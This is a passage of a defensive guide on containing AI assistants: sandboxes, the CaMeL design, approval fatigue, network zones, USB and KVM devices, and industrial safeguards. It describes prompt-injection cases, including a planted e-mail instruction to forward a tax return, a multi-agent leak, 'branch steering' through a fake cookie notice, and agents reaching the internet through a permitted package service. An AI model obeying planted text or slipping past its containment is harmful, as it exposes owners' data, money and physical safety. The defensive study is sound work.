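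Anthropic also moved Cowork's working loop to the host, because when the virtual machine failed, the assistant could not respond at all. Commands still run inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal. The earlier arrangement had one clear advantage because no process on the host could grant an exception to the isolation. Claude Code has such a process, which decides whether each command runs in the sandbox, so a persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval can get a command run outside it.

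IronClaw has a similar gap. Pirch and colleagues found that it confines tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server.

NVIDIA recommends applying the limits to everything the assistant starts, with network access only for the remote tool servers the owner has set up. An owner can test the limits by putting a harmless file outside the working folder and checking whether any add-on can open it. The test cannot cover remote tool servers, which can change after the owner has approved them. Anthropic suggests trying an unfamiliar server with fake data first.

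### Keeping data away from the plan

The measures so far limit what a hijacked assistant can do. Another approach is to rebuild the assistant so that text from outside cannot choose its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes the best-known example, Google DeepMind's CaMeL. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models, one that plans and one that reads outside text.

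Suppose the owner tells the assistant to summarise the latest e-mail from the accountant and send the summary to Maria. The e-mail contains a planted instruction to forward the household's tax return to a stranger. Following the descriptions in TechSpot and in Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the task goes like this:

1. The planning model sees the owner's request and the list of tools, but not the e-mail. It writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, has it summarised and sends the summary to Maria.
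2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the e-mail.
3. A second model reads the e-mail and writes the summary. It has no tools, so even if it follows the planted instruction, it can only produce text.
4. The interpreter records that the summary came from the e-mail.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the owner's rules on who may receive such data. If Maria is not permitted, it blocks the message or requests confirmation.

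The stranger's text arrives after the program is complete, so it cannot add a step, much like the input to a parameterised database query. The attacker can still put false statements into the summary, so Maria might receive a wrong account number.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the design after what he considered two and a half years of alarmingly little progress. Its main drawback is that it can do fewer kinds of work. If the owner asks the assistant to do whatever the accountant's e-mail requests, the planning model cannot write the program, because the steps are in the e-mail, which it isn't allowed to see. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose designs also gain security by preventing the assistant from solving arbitrary tasks.

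### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Other researchers' tests also show that CaMeL stops nearly all known attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own rival design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

CaMeL completes even fewer tasks when its rules about where data may go are turned on. With those rules on, it completed 18 of 48 tasks in a test in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which recommends letting the user approve some transfers that a strict rule would forbid. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), another rival design completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL on three models, and both designs blocked every attack.

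Researchers proposing a new design have an interest in showing that it beats CaMeL, and they also had to adapt CaMeL to their own test set-ups. But Peters-Gill and colleagues, who build on CaMeL, also found that it reduces usefulness. In a test with several cooperating assistants, adding CaMeL to each reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

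Their security test used 949 attacked tasks per model, with an extended version of AgentDojo:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 already resisted every attack in this test, so CaMeL could not improve its resistance. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. CaMeL's protection should matter most against wordings not used in training, because its guarantee comes from the order of the steps and does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

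The few attacks that got through CaMeL all used a gap between assistants. In one demonstration, a user told a coordinating assistant to send Julie a summary of job applicants. A second assistant fetched the records from a database that contained a planted instruction, and a third handled messages. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the third assistant, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third assistant sent the summary to Julie and also e-mailed it to an outsider.

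Peters-Gill and colleagues solve this by splitting each request into an instruction part and a data part. The interpreter keeps all tool output out of the instruction part. In their tests, no attack succeeded after this change, and the task success rates of the two strongest models fell by less than one further percentage point.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies as a gap. The employee in Anthropic's exercise pasted the attacker's words as a request, so CaMeL's planning model would have treated them as genuine instructions. Only CaMeL's rules on where data may go, or the limits around the assistant, could then have stopped the theft.

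### A version for screen control

Screen control is harder to divide in this way, because an assistant normally decides where to click by looking at the screen, which may show a stranger's text. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes its whole plan without seeing the screen. The plan includes alternatives for likely situations, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. As the plan runs, a second model uses the screen to identify which situation applies and where the buttons are.

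These plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. Roughly half the steps are alternatives that a given run doesn't use.

Foerster and colleagues say the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure is based on 109 tasks, which, judging by the published totals, are the ones Claude completed without the added protection. The protected version completed 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) when allowed five attempts at each.

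The lower figure is closer to what an owner would experience. Unlike in a benchmark, a failed attempt on a real computer can have consequences, such as moved files or a submitted form, and somebody has to notice the failure because no script identifies the successful attempt.

An attacker can still influence which branch the plan takes. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan contained a legitimate step for closing such notices, the second model returned the advertisement's position, and the click opened the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried to stop it by comparing the screenshot with the web page's code and having another model check each answer, but some attacks got past both.

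CaMeL's rules about data are little help when an assistant controls a screen. A rule can restrict a tool for sending e-mail because the tool's purpose is clear, but a click at certain coordinates might close a notice, delete a file or make a payment. These rules therefore work better with narrow tools, which were also harder to hijack than screen control in the Gray Swan benchmark.

### What approval requests achieve

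Asking a person before each action seems simpler than isolating the assistant, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the number of requests grew. It noticed this problem within weeks of launching Claude Code. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of requests, though this figure alone doesn't prove that they were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

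A sandbox reduces how often the assistant asks for approval, because the user no longer has to approve actions that cannot do harm outside the sandbox. In Anthropic's internal use, these requests fell by 84%. Anthropic's staff are mostly experienced with such tools and the company sells the product, so the reduction in an ordinary household could be quite different. The published figures also don't show whether people judged the remaining requests more carefully.

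Experienced users switched to automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted the assistant more often while it was working. This can be a sensible way to supervise, provided the user understands what the assistant is doing and stops it before it does damage such as deleting backups.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier for many approvals. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore presents auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox.

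The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking a person to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that people may approve requests without reading them, creating an "illusion of oversight". The recommendation is sound only if other limits make the remaining actions safe enough to run without confirmation. In the home office, confirmation would be worthwhile before unlocking the door, heating the printer, paying a bill, deleting anything from the storage box or writing to someone new.

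NVIDIA adds that an approval should count only once. If the owner approves one harmless change to a start-up file and the software saves the approval, a planted instruction could later make the assistant change the same file without a new request. This rule produces more requests, which is another reason to keep the list of exceptions short. It is also a nuisance for regular jobs, since an assistant that updates a calendar from e-mail every morning would need permission each time.

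The request must show what will happen, so the runtime should take the recipient, file names and amount from the action itself. Otherwise, a hijacked model could describe a theft as routine maintenance. Even an accurate request wouldn't have helped much in Anthropic's February exercise, because the employee already believed a colleague needed the job done.

### Independent tests and disclosed flaws

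Pirch and colleagues tested five attacks that a sandbox should stop: changing the assistant's program files, extracting its standing instructions, reading settings from the computer's environment, collecting credentials, and changing the configuration. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

OpenClaw, which does not use a sandbox by default, failed all five. IronClaw and NemoClaw each failed one, and Nanobot failed none. The researchers had turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default and works only on Linux, so a typical owner on Windows or a Mac would not have had this protection.

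NemoClaw gives the clearest evidence of what a sandbox adds, because it runs OpenClaw inside one. OpenClaw had five failures on its own and one inside NemoClaw. Across all 16 attacks in the study, however, OpenClaw failed every one and NemoClaw still failed 11. All four products let one user obtain another user's data and sent messages that the attacker had no right to send. A sandbox around the whole assistant does not keep its users' data separate or control whom it writes to.

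By May 2026, OpenClaw also had more than 100 entries in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. Five were critical and 41 were high in severity. The entries cover the whole program, not only its isolation, and popular software attracts more people looking for flaws, so the total does not fairly compare OpenClaw with a less popular assistant. It is still a good reason to install updates quickly and keep the program away from anything valuable.

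Anthropic has fixed the three start-up flaws in Claude Code and the upload route in Cowork, but gives no severity ratings for them. It says the failures were in parts it had built itself, such as the proxy that enforced the allowlist, while the established components, including the hypervisor and gVisor, worked throughout. Developers who build their own assistants would do well to use established isolation software and focus their testing on whatever they add to it.

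Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account of its failures and complained that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, making it hard to know how far to trust the products. An owner comparing two products can at least look for a plain statement of which folders, addresses and add-ons each sandbox covers.

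## Isolating wired networks, USB devices and machinery

A sandbox limits what an assistant can do on the computer it runs on, but it cannot protect a storage device that the assistant has permission to log in to. That protection has to come from the network, the cables and the other machines. The simplest measure is to leave the device unconnected.

### Whether to connect at all

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies advised organisations to use AI assistants only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive work, they suggested considering other solutions first, including dropping the task.

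One reason is that nobody can yet check reliably whether a set-up is safe. The agencies point out that test results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real use. Until tests and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that an assistant may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containing it and being able to undo its actions over efficiency.

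Broad access also lets a small failure do more damage. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a company gives an assistant access to its finance system, e-mail and contracts so that it can handle purchasing quickly. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the assistant uses, gains the assistant's rights, and then changes contracts and approves payments. These actions are logged as the trusted assistant's, which delays discovery.

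Taken literally, the advice rules out much of what people want from an assistant. E-mail is sensitive, for example, yet more than a third of the consumers in Menlo's 2026 report had connected it. The agencies also call for human approval and short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further than they advise.

The advice is meant for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, where one wrong action can affect thousands of people. A household can reasonably accept more risk, but it can still apply the advice to each connection separately. In the example home office, the assistant adds little by operating the door lock, and one wrong command could let in a burglar, so the lock should be disconnected from the assistant. A timer can run the heating instead. E-mail is a harder decision because it is both the most useful connection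 and the easiest one for a stranger to exploit. An owner who keeps e-mail connected has more reason to restrict everything else.

### Why one switch is not a boundary

A network switch records which machine is connected to each of its sockets and uses that record to deliver messages. An ordinary switch does not check whether the sender should be able to send messages to the recipient. Even a strict firewall on the router can't block a message from the desktop to the storage box, because the message goes straight across the switch without passing through the router.

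Engineers call this a flat network. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's NCSC and seven partners, gives the example of a contractor who connects to a plant's flat network to work on one piece of equipment and can then reach every other device.

Network segmentation puts a checkpoint between groups of machines:

1. The owner sorts the machines into zones according to what they need to do and how far the owner trusts them.
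2. A switch that supports zones delivers traffic only within the sender's zone.
3. Traffic for another zone has to pass through a firewall, which is often part of the router.
4. The firewall blocks the traffic unless a rule permits that sender to use that service on that recipient.

The default should be to block, following the same reasoning as an outbound allowlist. NCSC recommends this for the firewalls on individual devices too.

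A firewall can also let only one side open connections. It tracks which side opened each connection and lets only the replies back through. The desktop can then collect a file from the assistant's computer, but the assistant's computer cannot open a connection to the desktop.

Dividing a network into smaller zones leaves an intruder with fewer devices within reach. This is the main argument of *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A zone can be so small that a sensor can communicate only with its own controller. But somebody has to maintain the rules for each zone, so three zones are probably enough for a household.

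The firewall should be on the router, not only on the assistant's computer, where an assistant with administrator rights could switch it off. Installing firewall software on each device would also leave some unprotected, because many hubs, cameras and industrial controllers cannot run it.

**Separate credentials.** A zone gives little protection if one password works on both sides of its boundary. A rule that lets the assistant reach the hub's login page permits administrator logins as well as ordinary ones, so the administrator account needs its own password, which the owner never types or saves on the assistant's computer. Under NCSC's related "browse down" principle, the device someone uses to manage a system should be at least as trustworthy as that system, so nobody should change the router's settings from a computer that the assistant controls.

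A basic firewall rule also doesn't check what passes through a permitted connection. It lets in a planted instruction with the rest of the e-mail, and it can't block commands for the lock while allowing those for the lamps, because both go to the same address on the hub. Some firewalls can read individual commands, but they have to decrypt encrypted traffic first, which makes them a valuable target. It is easier to remove the lock from the assistant's hub account.

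### A network plan for the home office

This plan moves the assistant to a spare computer in its own zone. The desktop, the second computer and the storage box share a household zone, and the hub is in a third. The table lists the connections permitted between zones, and the firewall blocks all others.

| Opens the connection | To | Purpose | Login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare computer | Listed internet addresses | Use the model, the mailbox and a few websites | Accounts set up for the assistant where possible |
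| Spare computer | Hub | Control lamps and heating | Hub account without the lock |
| Desktop | Spare computer | Give instructions and collect finished files | Key kept on the desktop |
| Storage box | Spare computer | Back up the working folder | Read-only account used only for backups |
| Desktop | Hub and router | Change settings | A different administrator password for each |
| Household computers | Internet | Ordinary use | The owner's own accounts |
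| Hub | Listed internet addresses | Download updates | None |

The spare computer has no connection to the storage box, because the box collects the backups itself. To have the assistant work on a household document, the owner first copies it to the spare computer. This is less convenient than a shared folder, but the assistant can no longer delete the originals or read the household's other documents.

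The 3D printer stays on the desktop's USB port. The assistant can prepare a print, but the owner has to start it.

The assistant can act directly on only the spare computer and the ordinary hub account, according to the earlier reach calculation. Finished files are the main remaining path to the household zone. If the owner opens a program, or a document containing one, on the desktop, any harmful code in it runs with the owner's rights. The owner should treat those files like attachments from a stranger. The plan also doesn't address the mailbox, which can still receive password resets for other accounts.

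Many home routers cannot create zones like these. A guest network is a rough substitute, since it usually separates guest devices from the household's machines. But it may cover only Wi-Fi, and it rarely allows exceptions, so the assistant would probably lose access to the hub, and the owner would have to make the backups another way.

### Checking that the blocks work

CISA suggests first running new rules in a permissive mode, in which the firewall reports forbidden traffic without stopping it. This shows which legitimate connections the owner forgot. The owner can then turn on the blocks and test them from the spare computer:

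1. Open a permitted connection, such as the hub, to make sure the network is working at all.
2. Try the storage box, the second computer's remote login and the router's settings page. Use their numerical addresses, because a failed name lookup can look like a block.
3. Look for the refused attempts in the firewall's log. Without this check, a machine that happens to be switched off also seems to be blocked.
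4. Repeat the test over Wi-Fi, and over IPv6, the newer internet address system, which some routers cover with separate rules.

The log should be on the router or another machine that the assistant cannot change, in line with the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to keep assistants from writing to logs. The owner should repeat the test after a router update or when a new device joins the network.

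Trying to connect directly does not reveal indirect routes, such as the package service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet. The owner therefore has to check whether each permitted service would fetch a web address or run a program at the assistant's request.

The six agencies also recommend regularly testing whether an assistant can get around communication barriers by itself. Given what happened in the hacking tests of 2026, specialists with an isolated test network should do this, rather than owners in their homes.

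### USB devices

A network firewall cannot control what passes over a USB cable. File scanning helps only partly, because a USB device may not be a storage device, or may act as several kinds of device at once.

| Type the device reports | What it can do | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Carry files in and out | Scan files, stop programs from running, or allow reading only |
| Keyboard or mouse | Enter commands as the person logged in | Refuse new keyboards and mice |
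| Network adapter | Open another route around the firewall | Refuse new network adapters |
| Serial device | Exchange commands with a machine such as a printer | Let only one program use the port |

A memory stick with a hidden keyboard function can pass a virus scan because the attack is not in its files. Windows and Linux let an administrator block whole types of device, or approve individual devices by maker, model and serial number. The assistant must not have administrator rights, because it could use them to change these rules.

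A purpose-built attack device can get past even a good list of approved devices by copying the details of an approved keyboard, because devices supply their own identification, usually without proof. The list therefore protects well against a USB stick found in a car park, but less well against an attacker who knows what equipment the owner uses. A physical port cover or a charging cable without data wires does not depend on what the device reports.

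The same control works in the other direction. A computer that blocked new keyboards would have stopped Bigham's circuit board, unless the board imitated an approved keyboard.

**Passing one device to a virtual machine.** If an assistant in a virtual machine needs the printer, the owner can give it that device alone:

1. The owner selects the printer in the virtual machine's settings by its make, model and, if possible, serial number.
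2. The hypervisor disconnects the printer from the host's own software and forwards its traffic to the virtual machine.
3. The assistant can send commands to the printer but cannot use the host's other USB devices.

Some products can also give the virtual machine a whole USB controller, the chip that runs a group of sockets. The virtual machine then gets whatever anyone plugs into those sockets later, so this is a poor choice for an assistant.

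Passing the printer through to the virtual machine does not limit the commands the assistant can send it, so the assistant can still make it heat up. The assistant might also be able to replace the printer's firmware (its built-in software) over the same cable, and the printer could then identify itself as a keyboard the next time the owner connects it to the host. A device that an assistant has controlled should therefore be used only with the virtual machine.

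**Read-only media.** A write-once disc or a memory stick with a hardware write lock lets an assistant read manuals or photographs but not alter them. The switch on an SD card is weaker because it only signals the card reader not to write. A read-only setting in the operating system works as long as the assistant doesn't have permission to change it.

All of these protect the data on the medium, not the computer that reads it. A read-only disc can still contain malware or a document with a planted instruction.

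### KVM units

A network-connected KVM unit has the risks of both a USB device and a network connection. Security software on the target computer may detect the effects of an intruder's commands, but the keystrokes seem to come from an ordinary keyboard.

In research that The Hacker News (2026) reported in March, the security company Eclypsium found nine flaws in four makes of low-cost unit. Eclypsium's *Your KVM is the Weak Link* gives the details:

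| Unit | What an attacker could do | State of repair when published |
|---|---|---|
| Angeet ES3 | Place files on the unit without logging in, then take full control | No fix available |
| Sipeed NanoKVM | Change its Wi-Fi settings without logging in and move it to another network | Fixed |
| JetKVM | Guess passwords without limit, or install a false update by tampering with the download | Fixed |
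| GL-iNet Comet | Guess passwords without limit, install altered firmware, disrupt its first set-up, or take control through its circuit board | Two flaws fixed in a test version, two open |

The Angeet flaw that allowed file access without a login scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Exploiting the Comet's circuit-board flaw required opening the unit, so the risk is greater in a shared office than in a locked cupboard. Eclypsium says in one place that GL-iNet was planning fixes for the Comet's two open flaws, and in another that it was not. GL-iNet seems to have fixed the circuit-board flaw in a later release, 1.8.2. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, lists that release as a patch, and the US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2026-32291* (2026), cites its release notes.

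Eclypsium sells firmware scanning, so it has a financial interest in the subject, but the manufacturers' fixes confirm much of what it found. It overstates one risk when it says that starting a computer from a virtual disk gets around disk encryption. An attacker who does this still needs the key to read an encrypted disk, but could erase the disk or wait for the owner to unlock it.

Strangers can reach many of these units over the internet. The company RunZero counted 404 exposed units in June 2025, and Eclypsium reported 1,611 for January 2026, though better scanning may explain part of the increase. Eclypsium also cites a Microsoft report of actual misuse, in which North Korean remote workers used such units to operate laptops supplied by their employers.

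Eclypsium recommends keeping KVM units in a separate network zone, protecting them with strong passwords, and reaching them from outside only through a VPN (an encrypted connection with its own login). It also advises installing updates, but the minimum version it names for the Comet is older than the one with the fixes, so owners should install the newest release. SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, advises against using a unit from a maker you do not trust. A unit that stores an attacker's program can reinfect the computer it controls, even after the owner has reinstalled everything on that computer.

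If the owner turns on a KVM unit's tools for the assistant, the firewall can only allow or block the assistant's connection to the unit. It can't control what the assistant then types on the target computer. The owner should assume the assistant can reach everything on that computer, and should unplug the unit from it when the job is finished.

### Machinery and language models

The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) points out that engineers designed many industrial systems for safety and reliability, not to withstand hackers. Some of these systems are too old to receive security updates. An assistant connected to them can also injure people, so the official advice is stricter than for office computers.

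Nine agencies from seven countries published that advice in December 2025 in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. "Safety" here means physical safety. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information.

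The wording is strong, but it is not a ban or a legal requirement, and it does not cover every use. A language model could still summarise maintenance reports or suggest when to replace a bearing, but under this wording it should not decide whether a boiler is safe to restart. The two kinds of use can be hard to tell apart, because a late maintenance warning may also put people in danger.

The agencies expect language models to work mostly in the business network, on data exported from the plant. Simpler predictive models, which look for patterns in measurements, typically run closer to the machines. In the agencies' example, an AI system has to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. They warn that a wrong prediction could lead staff to replace equipment too early. This costs money but is much less serious than a wrong command to a running generator.

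**Pushing data out.** The agencies encourage plants to send data to the AI system rather than let it connect inward:

1. A program inside the plant network selects the readings that the AI system needs.
2. The program opens an outbound connection and sends them to a server in a buffer zone between the plant and the office.
3. The assistant reads the copy on that server.
4. The firewall refuses every connection that someone outside tries to open into the plant.

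The assistant never gets a login to the plant network, so a hijacked assistant has no standing route to the controllers. However, outbound connections carry replies, so an attacker who takes over the buffer server could try to exploit a flaw in the plant's sending program by returning a malicious reply.

**Keeping a person in control.** The agencies want plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before the operators notice it. For example, if an assistant suggests running a pump faster, an operator checks the suggestion against a separate pressure gauge before entering the new speed at the ordinary control panel. The separate gauge is essential because an operator who looks only at the assistant's own summary has little to check the suggestion against.

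Operators can also lose the skills they need for this. The agencies recommend that operators keep practising manual work and learn to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. False alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

If a plant lets an assistant send commands, a gateway can check them first. NCSC recommends accepting only messages with the expected structure and values. For example, the gateway might accept pump speeds between 20% and 60% and reject any other command. It would block harmful commands outside those limits from a hijacked or confused assistant, but it would still allow a speed of 60% when that was wrong for the conditions at that moment.

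AI-controlled processes need a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA and its partners advise setting thresholds in advance for when to switch, such as a minimum accuracy. A pump's ordinary controller, for instance, should be able to keep the pump at a safe speed when the assistant is slow, wrong or disconnected. Plant staff have to practise the switch before they need to make it.

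A plant may also acquire AI without choosing to, because some industrial devices now include AI features, which may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to ask for details about these features, find out whether the device can work without the maker's cloud service, and agree on how to turn the features off.

### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, lets data leave the plant's network but lets no replies back in. In a common design, the plant's side has only a light transmitter and the other side has only a receiver. The hardware has no part that could carry a signal back, so a wrong setting cannot open a return path as it could in a firewall.

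Ordinary network connections depend on replies that confirm delivery, so a program on the plant's side has to supply them locally, and another program rebuilds the connection on the far side. The sender cannot find out whether anything was lost, so such systems often send data more than once or add information that lets the receiver repair errors.

NCSC cautions that a diode controls only the direction of data. An outward diode stops commands from entering the plant, but any confidential data the sending program transmits can still leave. Malware can still get in through an inward diode, though data can't leak out. NCSC also advises against using two diodes, one in each direction, with ordinary software to coordinate them, because this recreates a two-way connection.

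An outward diode lets an assistant read every measurement but not open a valve, so it can influence the plant only by persuading a person. A hijacked assistant could falsely report that a tank is nearly empty, and an operator who trusts the report might fill the tank until it overflows. The tank still needs its own gauge and a fill limit that does not depend on the report.

### Limits that software cannot override

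Machine builders use hard-wired limits, often called interlocks, that act directly on the power or the mechanism without relying on a computer. A thermal fuse in a heater melts at a set temperature and breaks the circuit. A switch at the end of a track can cut the motor's power before the moving part hits the frame.

Pressing an emergency stop button opens a safety circuit that removes power from the dangerous parts of a machine. In a well-designed machine, the circuit stays open until somebody resets it by hand, and a broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button. A "stop" command in an app may not work, because the software that receives it may have failed or be under an attacker's control.

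A limit is independent of the assistant only under certain conditions:

- it has its own sensor;
- it acts on the power or the mechanism, without passing through the controller that the assistant commands;
- nobody can change its setting over the network or the USB cable.

A limit on the 3D printer can easily fail these conditions. Many printers have a maximum temperature set in their firmware, but anyone who can replace the firmware over USB can remove that limit. A thermal fuse in the heater circuit would still work. The owner could also put a mechanical timer on the printer's plug so that it has no power at night. A smart plug would be a poor substitute if the assistant can control it through the hub.

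Cutting power is not always safe. A cooling pump has to keep running, and a door lock must let people out during a fire. The designer has to choose a safe state for each machine, which is sometimes to keep running at low speed. These limits also prevent only the dangers that somebody anticipated, so a printer that stays below its temperature limit can still ruin every part it makes.

### What an air gap stops, and how people cross it

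An air gap stops an attacker from reaching a machine over a network and stops the machine from sending data out the same way. An assistant behind an air gap can't use a model on its developer's servers, so the model must run on the same isolated network.

Isolated machines still need updates, and people still need records from them. Staff use USB drives and other portable media to bring in firmware and take out logs, according to *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute. Each transfer briefly connects the machine to the outside, even though a person carries the data instead of a cable.

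The best-known attack of this kind is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It could spread on USB drives, and investigators widely believe that one carried it across the plant's air gap. Forescout describes a more ordinary threat, in which criminals have adapted banking malware called Ramnit to infect engineering computers. Forescout sells protection against such threats and names no affected plant, so its account shows a possible route but not how common such infections are.

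Maintenance laptops can also carry malware into an isolated network, because a technician may use the same laptop in several plants and on the internet in between. NCSC warns that this malware can spread through a production network once the technician plugs the laptop in. It also mentions unsecured radio links that are missing from network diagrams. A KVM unit with its own Wi-Fi creates a similar link.

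An AI assistant can affect an air-gapped machine through files that people carry to it. For example, an engineer might ask an assistant in the office to write new settings for a controller, then take them into the plant on a USB drive. If a planted instruction or a simple mistake has changed one value, the engineer carries the error across the air gap. A virus scan is unlikely to detect a wrong pressure value in a well-formed file.

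A plant can keep its own USB drives, scan them on a separate computer, and check that firmware carries the maker's digital signature. The laptop that programs the controllers should not run an assistant, browse the web or leave the site. If an assistant helped write the settings, a second engineer should compare each value with the machine's documented limits.

Some owners need an air gap only in an emergency, and NCSC recommends a tested plan for disconnecting. On a flat network, a plant can do little except cut every outside connection. If the network is divided into zones, the plant can cut off just the affected service or supplier, and data can keep flowing out through a one-way data diode.

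The home office also needs a short isolation plan. If the assistant's model runs on outside servers, unplugging the router from the internet cuts the assistant off from it, but scripts the assistant has already started can keep deleting files. The owner should first unplug the spare computer's network cable and turn off its Wi-Fi, then disconnect any USB or KVM link to other machines. A practice run beforehand would help the owner learn which cable is which.

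### What has been tried with AI assistants

Most of these measures, including network zones, separate credentials, USB controls, data diodes, interlocks and air gaps, come from older security and safety engineering, not from tests with AI assistants. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners report no tests of their recommendations, and Eclypsium examined KVM units as targets for ordinary attackers rather than AI assistants.

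There is little direct evidence of how well these safeguards work. Google published no figures for the confirmation step it added to Gemini's device actions, and Bigham's keyboard experiment did not test a remedy. The break-in at Hugging Face was an unplanned test of network limits, and the limits failed at a service that OpenAI had permitted.

Older evidence applies best to barriers that work the same way whoever tries to get past them. A data diode has no return path for a person or a language model, and a thermal fuse melts at the same temperature whichever of them turned on the heat. The evidence applies less well to rules with exceptions, because an assistant can try every exception quickly and persistently. It is least certain to apply to human approval, because people pay less attention as the number of requests increases.
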